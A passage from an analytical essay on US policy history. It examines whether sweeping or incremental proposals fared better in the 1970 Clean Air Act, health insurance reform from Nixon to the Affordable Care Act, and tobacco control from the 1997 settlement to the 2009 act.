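Charles O. Jones, a political scientist who studied these laws, called this kind of lawmaking speculative augmentation. Legislators normally start from the existing law and ask what regulators can administer, what engineers can build and what the regulated companies will tolerate. They then make a small change and seek a majority for it. Jones argued that in 1970 the majority came first. Most members were ready to vote for strong action, but nobody had specified what it should be, so the bills' sponsors had to guess how much would satisfy the public. Each new proposal made the previous one look weak. *Air pollution and contemporary environmental politics*, a 1973 article, describes the result as "policy beyond capability", which governments may find difficult to implement and enforce.

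Some legal scholars have compared the contest between Nixon and Muskie to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each stood to lose credit by offering less than the other, so both kept offering more and ended up with a stricter law than either wanted. The evidence that Daniels and colleagues collected fits this account of Nixon well. Whitaker remembered Nixon telling him not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because it was impossible. The account is less convincing for Muskie, at least by the autumn. He argued for strict standards in closed meetings, where he had no audience to impress, and turned down a compromise that his colleagues would have accepted.

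It is hard to say how much *Vanishing Air* contributed. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations considers it the most severe challenge to Muskie that year, and the final law has a lot in common with Nader's letter. But the law's main ideas have other known sources. Nixon had proposed national standards, Eagleton wanted deadlines, and the idea of citizen suits came from the law professor Joseph Sax, through a senator who was a close friend of Muskie's. Nader's group probably contributed more pressure than content.

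Muskie's March bill looked weak beside its rivals, and he abandoned it. So however much the outside pressure mattered, it did not work through a contrast effect, which would have made the bill look reasonable next to Nader's demands and led Congress to pass something like it. When politicians are competing for credit on a popular issue, a larger demand can make a moderate proposal harder to defend.

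### What happened to the deadlines

The final law required cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could grant a single one-year extension. In May 1972 its first head, William Ruckelshaus, refused to grant one because the carmakers had not shown that the technology was unavailable.

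A federal appeals court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider, and in April 1973 he postponed the 1975 limits by a year. He set weaker interim limits in their place, with stricter ones for California. Congress granted a further delay in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo had made fuel scarce. In 1977 it moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit. Carmakers did not have to meet the original nitrogen oxide target until the 1990s.

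The deadlines still changed what companies built. In 1973 General Motors said that fitting catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons in exhaust into less harmful gases, to its 1975 models was out of the question. By 1975 the company had put them in 85% of its cars, according to an article in the Congressional Record. The interim limits were enough to cause this change, which suggests that a missed target can force companies to adopt new technology if regulators replace it with one that is still demanding.

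The deadlines also changed who had to ask for a new law. Under the 1967 act, carmakers benefited if Congress did nothing. After 1970, the strict limits applied by default, and the industry had to go back to regulators, judges or legislators for each delay. It won several, always with conditions. John Quarles of the EPA told The Robert MacNeil Report's *Clear Air Debate* that he did not regard the relaxations then before Congress as a sellout.

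In 1997 the EPA estimated that air pollution control between 1970 and 1990 had cost $523 billion and produced $22.2 trillion in benefits, mostly from early deaths avoided, with both figures in 1990 dollars. The benefit estimates ranged from $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion, and even the lowest was more than ten times the costs. The EPA was assessing its own work, though outside experts reviewed the study.

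The EPA reached its $22.2 trillion estimate by comparing what actually happened with a hypothetical country in which all pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970, and it counted the effects of state and local rules as well as federal ones. The estimate is often taken as proof that the sweeping law paid off, but the EPA did not compare the 1970 act with a weaker one. Without the Senate bill, Congress would very probably have passed something like the House bill, which already had national standards. Some of the $22.2 trillion would have come from that bill too, and the EPA's figures don't show how much.

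### Did the weak laws help or delay?

One reading of this history is that the earlier laws made the 1970 act easier to write and carry out. *A Half Century of Progress*, written by former EPA staff for the EPA Alumni Association, presents the act as the culmination of a series of laws that built up federal and state programs. There is good evidence for this view. The 1970 act gave the EPA only thirty days to propose its first air quality standards, which was feasible because HEW had been preparing criteria under the 1967 act. The states that had to write the new plans already had air pollution agencies, many of them built with federal grants. The subcommittee that wrote the bill had existed since 1963, and its members had learned from the earlier laws to distrust what carmakers told them.

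Even the wording of the weak laws mattered. The 1967 act included a general aim to "protect and enhance" the quality of the air, and Congress kept the phrase in 1970. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that, because of this phrase, the EPA could not approve state plans that let clean air get significantly dirtier. Congress added detailed rules on this to the law in 1977, in the same amendments that delayed the car limits.

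On the other reading, the weak laws delayed real action until public anger overrode them. The best evidence for this is that Muskie, who had designed the 1967 act and so had a reason to defend it, was slow to give up on it. In 1968 he warned a meeting of both chambers against "the straitjacket of Federal standards", and his first bill of 1970 tried to repair the old system.

But a stronger law probably could not have passed in 1967. Muskie and a coal-state chairman opposed Johnson's proposed national limits for industry, and there was no public demand to overcome their opposition. Two opinion researchers' 1967 list of 23 public concerns did not include pollution. So the delay was at most three years, and probably less.

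The 1967 act also did not relieve the pressure for a stronger law in 1970. In the carbon tax experiments, a small measure stopped reducing support for the large one when people learned how little the small one would achieve. Nader's group told the public much the same about the 1967 act, and the act's failure became one of the strongest arguments for a tougher law. The earlier, weaker laws supplied the agencies, the research and some of the text for the 1970 act, but its strict targets came from the political competition of that year.

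### How much depended on public attention

The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations would have expected slightly stronger federal enforcement and more money without the surge of public concern. That is close to Muskie's March bill. If the commission is right, public attention accounts for most of the difference between an incremental law and a sweeping one.

Public attention to pollution was exceptional. In a 1971 poll for the White House, 77% of respondents wanted the government to close factories that continually broke pollution laws, and 45% wanted polluting plants shut even if many of their neighbors lost their jobs. This support made it dangerous for Nixon to object in public and hard for carmakers to find allies, and the industry lost despite intense lobbying. Sweeping proposals may well always provoke opposition, but in 1970 the opponents had to wait. Four months after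 signing the law, Nixon privately assured car executives that his views were pro-business and that his administration was often fighting a delaying action. The postponements began once the public had moved on to fuel shortages and inflation.

Campaigners can't count on creating such a moment. Earth Day was organized, and much of the rise in public concern followed it, but the commission could not establish that the event caused the rise. The 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill was an accident, and the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie came from the approaching presidential election. The case shows that a sweeping law can pass when voters in both parties rank a problem among their top concerns and their leaders compete to solve it. It provides little evidence about a sweeping bill introduced when most voters care more about other things.

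The drafters seem to have expected the attention to fade. Billings and his Republican counterpart, Tom Jorling, replaced "may" with "shall" throughout the bill because they believed officials would delay if given a choice. The citizen suits let private groups take the EPA to court if it failed to act, and they soon did. After one such case, a judge threatened to jail Ruckelshaus unless he imposed traffic controls on Los Angeles. The act remained in force after the popularity that produced it had faded, and decades later the EPA was using it to regulate greenhouse gases.

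## US health insurance reform from 1974 to 2010

The Clean Air Act passed in less than a year, but the campaign to provide health insurance to all Americans took decades. Its supporters repeatedly had to choose between accepting a partial plan and holding out for a better one. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who led the campaign in Congress, changed his mind about which to choose.

By 1970 the federal government insured people over 65 through Medicare and some of the poor through Medicaid. Most workers had private insurance through their employers and lost it if they lost their jobs.

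### Nixon's offer and the unions' refusal

In 1971 Kennedy and Representative Martha Griffiths proposed a single-payer system, in which the government pays everyone's medical bills out of taxes. It would have absorbed Medicare and Medicaid and ended thousands of private insurance plans (Furrow 2011, *Health Reform and Ted Kennedy*). The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, and the United Auto Workers supported the bill.

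President Nixon announced a rival plan that February. Employers would have to provide insurance, a federal plan would cover poor families, and insurers would have to accept people who were already ill. Kennedy said Nixon's plan would bring insurers "a windfall of billions of dollars annually".

*Policy Escalation* (Sledge 2023) shows from White House papers that Nixon's health insurance plan grew mainly out of welfare reform. Officials wanted better insurance for the poor but realized that the poor might then have better coverage than many workers, so they had to do something for workers too. They also saw Kennedy as a likely opponent in the 1972 election, and an internal memo of March 1971 included blocking his plan among the administration's aims. Kennedy's bill probably made health insurance more urgent for Nixon without supplying the ideas for Nixon's plan.

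Nixon's plan had little support in either party. In February 1974 he proposed a larger one, meant to cover the whole population. It included prescription drugs, which Congress did not add to Medicare until 2003. The choice in 1974 was therefore between two sweeping proposals.

By 1974, Kennedy was looking for a deal with Nixon, though the popular story that he turned Nixon down is a fair description of 1971. He and Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that writes tax laws, introduced a bill that kept a role for private insurers and made patients pay part of their medical costs. His aides also met Nixon's in secret at a church near the Capitol. Stuart Altman, who negotiated for Nixon, says in Kane's *Conversation* (2012) that everyone in the church thought they had agreed, but that the agreement fell apart outside it.

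Accounts differ on how far Kennedy moved. WBUR's *Kennedy's 40 Year Push for Universal Coverage* (2009) reports that he never accepted Nixon's requirement that employers provide insurance. Rashi Fein, an economist who advised both Kennedy and the unions, remembered the Kennedy–Mills bill as including such a requirement.

The unions refused to support the bill. In the Miller Center's *Rashi Fein Oral History*, Fein says they objected to the charges for patients, but he thinks they "overplayed" their hand. They expected the November election to produce a very liberal Congress that would pass something better. They were also annoyed that Kennedy had not warned them of his compromise, which they learned about from the newspapers. Ralph Nader's organization accused Kennedy of selling out to the insurance industry. Nixon resigned in August, on the day a committee was due to vote on a compromise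 that he and Mills had reached.

The unions correctly predicted that the election would produce a much more liberal Congress, but they overlooked the president's veto. In the bargaining model described earlier, waiting helps only if a friendlier veto player is likely to take over soon. The election left Gerald Ford in the White House, and Bird's *The Outlier* notes that Nixon and Ford had both promised to veto Kennedy's single-payer plan. Democrats still lacked the two-thirds of the Senate needed to override a veto.

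It is less clear that the unions threw away a law. Fein recalls that no plan had the votes that summer, whether Nixon's, Kennedy and Mills's or the doctors' association's, and that "everybody can make alliances to block everything." Sledge finds that Nixon's plan had real momentum, but adds that Russell Long, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, was skeptical and preferred his own bill, which covered only catastrophic costs. According to Furrow, the political historian Flint Wainess argues that Congress might well have passed a reform with some luck and a longer session. On balance, a deal was possible, but no plan had a majority ready to vote for it, and the unions made passage less likely.

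Kennedy later told the Boston Globe that he might have missed an opportunity by not working more closely with Nixon, according to KFF Health News' *A Timeline of Kennedy’s Health Care Achievements And Disappointments* (2009). "We should have jumped on that," he said. Chris Jennings, who advised President Clinton on health policy, recalls in the Miller Center's *Christopher Jennings Oral History* that Kennedy saw it as a historic lost opportunity. The stronger claim that Kennedy called it his biggest regret comes from the historian Alvin Felzenberg, who spoke to Mother Jones for *Kennedy and Health Care Then and Now* (2009). Kennedy's regret is good evidence of what he learned but weaker evidence that a deal was available, because he was judging with the knowledge that nothing better came for 35 years.

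### Carter and the argument over steps

A friendlier president, Jimmy Carter, took office in 1977. Stuart Eizenstat, who ran policy for his campaign, told the Miller Center that the auto workers' union had made its endorsement conditional on Carter's support for mandatory universal insurance. As president, Carter wanted to control hospital costs first.

Kennedy and Carter both accepted that coverage would have to expand in stages. Kennedy was willing to begin with children, then add people up to 25, then 35, provided that a single law fixed the timetable. Carter wanted to pass the first stage and let Congress debate the next one if it went well. Kennedy thought supporters couldn't expect to beat the same opponents every few years. Congress put deadlines in the Clean Air Act for the same reason, so that opponents would have to ask it for each delay. But a timetable only helps if the law passes,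 and Congress passed neither man's plan. Fein, who helped write a bill meant to satisfy both, admitted that it was so complicated that he had probably forgotten it within six months.

Carter said in 2010 that the country would already have comprehensive health care if Kennedy had not blocked his proposal. The sociologist Jill Quadagno told WBUR that the two had privately negotiated a compromise that might have worked, before a weak economy and the Iran hostage crisis intervened. Kennedy ran against Carter for the Democratic nomination in 1980 and lost.

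Kennedy later turned to smaller reforms. He sponsored a 1986 law, known as COBRA, that lets people who leave a job keep its insurance for a time at their own expense. Fein and others who had worked with him on universal coverage testified against his smaller bills. At one hearing, Kennedy replied that he would not "hold hostage" people he could help now for the sake of something bigger that they could not have. When the newly elected senator Paul Wellstone, who had campaigned for national health insurance, wanted a seat on his committee, Kennedy first got him to promise to support partial measures if the full plan failed.

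### The Clinton plan and its rivals

By 1991 the prospects for reform looked good again. The American Prospect's *Pragmatic Road Toward National Health Insurance* (1991) reported that business, unions, governors and the public all sensed that major changes were inevitable. They agreed less about what the changes should be. In 1990 a bipartisan commission of leading health legislators had approved a plan with an employer requirement by only 8 votes to 7, and Jennings thinks the close vote, if anything, slowed reform down.

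President Clinton sent Congress his plan in the autumn of 1993. It would have required employers to pay most of their workers' premiums, made everyone enroll through regional purchasing bodies, and let the government limit how fast premiums rose. Senator John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, proposed requiring individuals to buy insurance instead. Representative Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, proposed making insurance cheaper and easier to get without requiring anyone to buy it. The table compares these plans with the earlier ones and the law that eventually passed.

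| Plan | Who had to provide or buy insurance | Help for people with low incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–Griffiths, 1971 | Nobody, since the government insured everyone | Automatic coverage |
| Nixon, 1974 | Employers | A subsidized public plan |
| Clinton, 1993 | Employers and individuals | Subsidies |
| Chafee, 1993 | Individuals | Vouchers |
| Cooper, 1993 | Nobody | Subsidies |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | Individuals and larger employers | Wider Medicaid and subsidies |

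If contrast worked in Congress as it does in surveys, Clinton's plan should have made the Chafee and Cooper bills more attractive, and at first it seemed to. Chafee's co-sponsors included Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, and a leading association of large companies endorsed Cooper's bill over Clinton's in early 1994. Then support for Clinton's plan fell, and so did Republican interest in the alternatives. The bargaining model suggests this happened because opponents of reform make concessions when they expect a worse outcome otherwise, and by the summer of 1994 they no longer expected one. According to WBUR, Republicans decided that blocking Clinton on health care would help them win the House, which they did that November.

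Clinton had also narrowed his own room for compromise. In January 1994 he told Congress that he would veto any bill that did not guarantee insurance to every American, which ruled out Cooper's bill. He was publicly holding out for universal coverage, but a veto would have left in place the status quo, which his opponents preferred.

Delay and bad management also hurt the plan. The task force that wrote it had hundreds of members, yet outsiders thought it small and secretive. Jennings says it offended the committee chairs and government departments that normally write such laws. The administration put its budget first, and by the time the health bill appeared, groups that had been neutral had turned against it. Insurers ran television advertisements in which a couple named Harry and Louise worried about losing their coverage. The plan's breadth contributed to these problems, since a bill that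 reorganizes a whole industry takes long to write and gives almost every group something to dislike, but a faster and more tactful White House could have avoided some of them.

The closest thing to an available compromise was a bill that the Senate Finance Committee approved in July 1994, with some Republican votes, after dropping the employer requirement. Chafee and a small group from both parties tried to build on it. The Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, gave up in September, and neither chamber voted on passing any plan. Kennedy blamed the Republicans most, and did not think the bipartisan group had made a serious effort. Altman's explanation, which he first formed in 1974, is that every big lobby supported reform in general but preferred no law to another group's plan.

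### Two narrow laws

Within three years Congress passed two narrower laws, both sponsored by Kennedy with a Republican partner. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), written with Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, limited insurers' power to turn away people with existing illnesses when they changed jobs, and stopped insurers from cancelling a policy because someone fell ill. No senator voted against it. Supporters said it would help up to 25 million people a year, but nearly all of them already had insurance. The law did not limit what insurers could charge, so a sick person buying an individual policy could be entitled to insurance but unable to afford it.

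The State Children's Health Insurance Program of 1997, which Kennedy proposed with Orrin Hatch of Utah, gave states money to insure children whose families earned too much for Medicaid and too little to buy a policy. An increase in cigarette taxes helped pay for it. The law reduced the number of people without insurance, and by 2010 the program covered nearly 8 million children at some point in the year.

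Little in HIPAA or the children's program was unique to Clinton's plan. His bill had rules against excluding the sick, but so did Chafee's and Cooper's. HIPAA contained no employer requirement, subsidies or limit on premiums. Clinton would have insured children along with their parents. A closer precedent for the children's program is Kennedy's offer to Carter to start with children, though the program lacked Kennedy's timetable for covering everyone else.

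One interpretation is that the failed reform effort of 1993 and 1994 helped produce these laws. The debate had made lost coverage a national issue, and Republicans who had blocked reform needed an achievement to show voters in 1996. Furrow gives this view some support by arguing that small steps that meet real needs can lay the foundation for larger ones, although he accepts that incrementalism can also work against reform.

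The other interpretation is that Congress could have passed the smaller rules years earlier, and that the sweeping plan delayed them. COBRA supports this, since a Republican president signed it in 1986 without the recent failure of a larger plan to make it easier to pass. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush proposed rules to protect people with existing illnesses, and by 1993 the idea had backing in both parties. But while complete reform seemed possible, its supporters had little reason to pass this popular part separately and lose the votes it might attract to the rest.

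The second interpretation is more convincing for HIPAA, and the delay was probably three or four years. The children's program is harder to classify. It needed new money, and even in 1997 it failed once because it conflicted with a budget agreement between Clinton and the Republican leaders. It would have been harder to pay for in 1993, when the deficit was much larger. Nobody can show that the attention left over from the defeat of Clinton's plan got it passed.

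The two laws did not lead quickly to anything larger either. The number of uninsured Americans rose from about 40 million in 1993 to about 50 million in 2010. The narrow laws may have relieved the pressure for reform, but the memory of 1994 had also frightened Democrats away from the subject, which explains the delay at least as well. Congress did eventually build on HIPAA. In 2010 it rewrote the sections of federal law that HIPAA had created, so that insurers could no longer refuse sick people or charge them more.

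### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 drew on many earlier moderate proposals. Sledge traces its employer requirement, its wider coverage for people with low incomes and its protection for people who are already ill to Nixon's plan. The requirement that individuals buy insurance was in Chafee's bill and in the 2006 Massachusetts law, which Kennedy helped pass and Mitt Romney, a Republican governor, signed. Altman notes that people accused Obama of borrowing from Romney, and says that both borrowed from Nixon. Furrow reports that, when the act passed, it was forecast to extend insurance to 32 million more people and leave 19 million uninsured.

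Parts of the failed plans did come back, mostly from the moderate ones. This also weakens the case for holding out. Unions rejected the Kennedy–Mills bill as too friendly to insurers, but the law that passed 36 years later still left private insurance at the center of the system.

Two more ambitious ideas competed for attention in 2009. Single payer took up little time because Democratic leaders excluded it from the start, but the public option, a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones, took up a great deal. The House passed a bill containing it in November. In the Senate, Democrats needed all 60 members of their caucus to end debate, and Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut refused to support the public option. They dropped it in December and passed the bill 60 to 39.

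Supporters of the contrast effect can argue that the public option gave hesitant senators something to remove, so that they could vote for the rest as moderates. This may be true of a few Democrats, but it is hard to test. Removing the public option won no Republican votes for the final law, though the law resembled plans that many Republicans had once backed.

The argument that the public option wasted time is stronger, but incomplete. Jacob Hacker, the political scientist who had developed the idea, warned in January 2009 that the opportunity would be short and that Obama needed to settle the main features in the first half of his first year. The Senate did not vote until Christmas Eve, and in January a Republican won the seat that Kennedy had held until his death in August, ending the Democrats' 60-vote majority. A shorter argument over the public option would have left more time to merge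 the House and Senate bills. But the Finance Committee spent several of the lost months seeking Republican votes, a concession to moderates that won none on the final vote.

The House now had to accept the Senate's bill, with some amendments that could pass by a simple majority, or very likely get nothing. Liberals had attacked Obama for giving up single payer, much as the unions had attacked Kennedy in 1974, according to Brandeis University's *Senior Statesman of Health Care*. Dozens of House progressives had threatened to reject any bill without a public option, but they voted for the Senate's bill in March 2010. Among them was Dennis Kucinich of Ohio, a champion of single payer who had voted against the House's own, stronger bill in November because it was too weak.

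## US tobacco control from the 1997 settlement to the 2009 act

In June 1997 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to accept federal regulation and pay hundreds of billions of dollars if Congress would limit people's right to sue them. Anti-smoking groups therefore had an offer that their main opponents supported, which the unions holding out over health insurance in 1974 had lacked. The groups could not agree on whether to take it, and Congress did not pass it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained lasting power over cigarettes only in 2009.

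### Why the companies wanted a deal

The tobacco industry had lost only one case in nearly 40 years of lawsuits when the states tried a new approach. In May 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating poor people's smoking-related illnesses, and by the end of 1997, 41 states had sued. Lawyers also filed class actions, in which many smokers sue together and can match the companies' resources. This account comes from Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998), who were not neutral. Bloch held a post in a coalition that opposed legal protection for the companies, and Daynard had represented people suing them.

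The other threat was the FDA. In August 1996 it declared that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug, nicotine, and restricted their sale and marketing to young people. A federal judge upheld most of the rule in April 1997, but not its limits on advertising. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, credited the rule and the court victory with pushing the companies to negotiate. He had an interest in crediting his own administration, but the states' lawsuits alone don't explain why the companies offered to accept the FDA's authority.

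### The terms

Under the *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (National Center for Public Policy Research, 1997), the companies would pay $10 billion at once and then yearly sums rising from $8.5 billion to $15 billion, for a total of $368.5 billion over 25 years. They would raise cigarette prices to cover the cost, and *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane, 1998) expected a rise of about 62 cents on a pack that then cost $1.95. *The Tobacco Deal*, an economic analysis, put the companies' lost profits at about $1 billion a year and the government's gain at about $13 billion, so smokers would have paid most of the $368.5 billion. The price rise was also a health measure, since Redhead and Austin-Lane thought it might reduce underage smoking by as much as 20%.

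The deal would have confirmed the FDA's authority over tobacco. The agency could order companies to reduce nicotine, but it would have to wait at least 12 years before ordering them to remove it. Any such order would have to be technically feasible and not create a large black market. The companies would stop all outdoor advertising, the use of cartoons and human figures such as Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man, and sales through vending machines. If underage smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten, they would pay penalties of up to $2 billion a year.

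In return, Congress would end the states' lawsuits and all class actions. Individual smokers could still sue, but could not win punitive damages (awarded to punish a company, beyond compensation for harm) for anything the companies had done before the law passed. Each year the companies would pay no more in damages than about a third of their annual payment, and any excess would carry over to the next year. They could also subtract 80% of what they paid in damages from their annual payment. If a jury awarded a smoker $1 million, the company would lose $200,000 and the public programs would receive $800,000 less.

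Only Congress could limit lawsuits in this way, so the deal had no force until Congress passed a law. Some of the advertising limits might have violated the constitutional right to free speech. The companies promised to sign contracts waiving that objection, which Congress could not have forced them to do.

### The split among health advocates

Matthew Myers, a lawyer at the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, had advised the attorneys general during the secret talks, and his organization backed the resulting deal. Novelli, president of its Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, argued in *Agreement with the Tobacco Industry* (1997) that the deal could achieve more than advocates could realistically gain by any other means. The campaign pointed out that the FDA's authority was under appeal and that the states' lawsuits relied on untested legal arguments.

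C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had led the FDA when it wrote the 1996 rule, wanted stronger terms. At the request of members of Congress, they convened a committee of health groups, which concluded in July 1997 that the deal fell far short of good policy. By February 1998 they opposed giving the industry any concessions. Bloch and colleagues report that Koop had already declined to speak for the groups open to a deal, because he couldn't understand why they were not "carrying the carrot out further in front of the horse".

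Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, rejected the whole approach. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) reports that he and his allies wanted to bankrupt the industry and trusted states and cities more than Congress. One group picketed Myers's office with "wanted" posters accusing him of selling out public health.

Two coalitions formed. ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society and most of the other large national health associations, was prepared to consider some legal protection for the companies. In a memo, the White House's Domestic Policy Council described its members as generally more moderate than Koop and Kessler. Save Lives, Not Tobacco, a coalition of more than 350 mostly local and state groups, rejected any protection. When Koop and Kessler called a press conference in February 1998 to show a united front against protection,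 five ENACT members surprised them with a letter accepting a limited form of it.

The case for refusing the deal grew stronger during these months. The lawsuits continued while Congress debated, and the companies' position got worse, whereas in the bargaining model refusing an offer leaves things as they were. By May 1998 Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled for a total of $36 billion, without giving the companies protection from other people's lawsuits. Minnesota also forced them to open an archive of 30 million documents. Opponents of the deal concluded that the states could win many of its benefits without granting that protection, but no state could give the FDA authority over cigarettes.

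### The McCain bill

In November 1997, Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill based on the deal. By then Clinton had said he could not accept the deal as written, and newly released industry documents were making legal protection for the companies harder to defend. The Senate Commerce Committee, which McCain chaired, approved a much tougher version on April 1, 1998, by 19 to 1.

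McCain's bill would have cost the companies at least $516 billion over 25 years and raised prices by $1.10 a pack. That figure ignored the fall in sales that higher prices would cause. After adjusting for that fall, the Domestic Policy Council's *Comparison of McCain Manager's Amendment, McCain as Amended, Hatch and Settlement* (1998) put the bill at $408 billion in 1999 dollars. A rival bill by Senator Orrin Hatch, which closely followed the 1997 deal, came to $291 billion. McCain's bill was about 40% more expensive with or without the adjustment.

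The committee's version also gave the companies much less in return. It capped their damages at $6.5 billion a year but did not ban class actions, according to CancerNetwork's *Senate Bill Prompts Tobacco to Withdraw From Settlement*. A week after the vote, Steven Goldstone, the head of RJR Nabisco, declared the 1997 deal "dead", and California Healthline's *SETTLEMENT* reports that the other four major companies quickly agreed.

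The tobacco companies then spent $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase and an expansion of government. Health groups couldn't afford to answer most of the advertisements. Ten months earlier, the same companies had promised to support a milder version, so a general dislike of regulation can't explain their opposition. This is unusually clear evidence that the stronger bill provoked it.

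The Senate debated the bill for four weeks. Senators voted to keep alive an amendment removing the companies' legal protection. Bloch and colleagues describe the majority as a mix of senators who opposed the protection and others who hoped the amendment would sink the bill. Republicans added tax cuts for married couples, money for fighting illegal drugs and a limit on the fees of lawyers who sued the industry. Clinton, who needed the bill's revenue for his other programs, opposed raising the price by $1.50 instead of $1.10 because he feared losing votes.

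On June 17 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate on the McCain tobacco bill, three votes short of the 60 required. A vote to keep the bill on the floor also failed, by 53 to 46, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* (1998). Time's *Up in Smoke* attributes the bill's defeat to Republican electoral calculations. In April, the party's leaders feared that voters would punish them for blocking a tobacco bill. In June, a poll partly paid for by the industry, with questions worded against the bill, found voters opposed by 57% to 34%. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky told Trent Lott, the majority leader, that the party could safely abandon the bill and that the tobacco companies would run advertisements defending senators who did.

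Senator Kent Conrad of North Dakota had introduced a more radical bill than McCain's, which would raise prices by $1.50 and give the companies no protection. McCain's bill fell between Conrad's and Hatch's, but its opponents still managed to present it as extreme.

After the defeat, Republican leaders offered something smaller. Oncology NEWS International's *House Republicans Pledge to Draft a New Tobacco Bill* describes a plan for penalties for teenagers caught smoking and an advertising campaign against smoking and drugs, with no rise in cigarette prices. The American Cancer Society said it would not accept "piecemeal solutions", and the ENACT coalition (1998) told House speaker Newt Gingrich that the plan would do little to protect children and would be a step backwards in some respects. ENACT had been willing to bargain with the cigarette companies, but it refused this narrow bill. It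 probably lost little by refusing, since economists expected higher prices to produce much of the reduction in smoking.

### The November 1998 settlement

The attorneys general had prepared for Congress to fail to pass a tobacco law. In May, California Healthline's *TOBACCO* carried a report that they and the industry were secretly discussing a scaled-back agreement that would not need federal legislation. The attorneys general announced the agreement in November, and 46 states signed it. The Vermont Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Announce Tobacco Settlement Proposal* (1998) called it the beginning of reform and urged Congress to give the FDA full authority over tobacco.

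| Item | June 1997 deal | November 1998 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to 2025 or over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $206 billion, plus over $40 billion to the four states that had already settled |
| FDA authority | Yes, including over nicotine | None |
| Penalties if underage smoking stayed high | Up to $2 billion a year | None |
| Outdoor advertising | Complete ban | Ban, except for small signs outside shops |
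| Images in advertising | No cartoons or people | No cartoons |
| Vending machines | Complete ban | No ban |
| Warnings on packs | New ones, on a quarter of the front | No change |
| Smoking in public buildings | Federal minimum standard | None |
| Public education | $500 million a year | $1.5 billion over five years, and a $250 million foundation |
| Limits on lawsuits | An end to state suits and class actions, and a cap on damages | An end to the states' own suits |

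Health groups had lost the FDA's authority and the penalties, the parts that would have kept up pressure on the companies. They kept many of the advertising limits, and individual smokers kept their right to join class actions. Part of the price rise arrived anyway when Philip Morris immediately raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a pack and the other companies followed, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Activists Worry That Tobacco Settlement Ceded Too Much*.

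The activists in that article also worried that, by ending the states' lawsuits, the settlement would reduce the pressure for anything stronger. Instead, the states came to depend on the money, which gave the officials who had led the attack on the industry a financial reason to keep it in business. The settlement did not require the states to spend the money on health. *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost To Curb Cigarette Use* (2004) reports that in fiscal 2003 they put 24% of it into health programs and used 36% to balance their budgets. When Philip Morris lost a $10.1 billion class action in Illinois, more than 30 attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond it had to post before appealing, because they feared that a bankruptcy would delay settlement payments to their states, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Tobacco Settlement Has Failed to Clear the Air* (2003).

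### The Supreme Court and the 2009 act

In August 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA power over tobacco. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2000, 5 to 4, ending the FDA's 1996 tobacco rule. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had warned in 1997 that the FDA's position in court was uncertain. Advocates who had rejected the 1997 settlement because they believed the FDA already had this power could no longer rely on it, and the companies no longer had to fear that the agency would act without Congress.

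In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which finally gave the FDA authority over tobacco. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes the act as a compromise between health groups and Philip Morris that grew out of the 1997 deal. The act put the 1996 marketing limits into force, banned most flavored cigarettes and required large pictorial warnings. It also repealed the federal preemption that had stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising.

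The act had substantial limits. The FDA may not ban cigarettes or require companies to reduce nicotine to zero. Before setting a standard, it must consider whether the standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected companies to use these conditions in years of lawsuits. Congress also exempted menthol from the flavor ban, barred states from setting their own product standards, and gave tobacco companies and growers three nonvoting seats on the FDA's 12-member scientific committee.

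Philip Morris had several reasons to support the act. As the market leader, it would gain from rules that made the market harder to change. Its internal documents show that it had been planning for FDA regulation for more than a decade, as part of a project to restore its reputation. A 1998 company legal paper also proposed that the government take on informing smokers about the risks, which Glantz and colleagues interpret as a way to shift legal responsibility. Glantz had fought the company for years, but the documents are good evidence of its motives.

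The 1997 terms were stronger on nicotine than the 2009 act because they would eventually have let the FDA order companies to remove it. The act was better for health groups in other ways. It required larger warnings, let states regulate advertising and did not limit lawsuits. Glantz and colleagues think health groups could have won more. Advocates had negotiated the bill's main terms years earlier, when Republicans seemed likely to dominate Washington, and did not reopen them after Barack Obama's election. Advocates gain less from waiting for a friendlier president if they don't raise their demands once he takes office.

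### Did the advocates lose a historic chance?

Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 1977 to 1981, asks in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) how the movement's leaders, "heroes all, nonetheless blew the opportunity of a lifetime." He argues that Myers had obtained concessions that would have been unimaginable a few years earlier, and that advocates who opposed any compromise turned the movement against those concessions. In his view, compromise takes more courage than continuing to fight. Pertschuk admits that Myers made mistakes, such as failing to keep other health leaders informed. In a review of the book, also titled *Smoke in their eyes*, Shatenstein thinks Pertschuk passes too lightly over Myers's decision to join the secret talks on his own, after which it was hard to persuade many allies to follow him.

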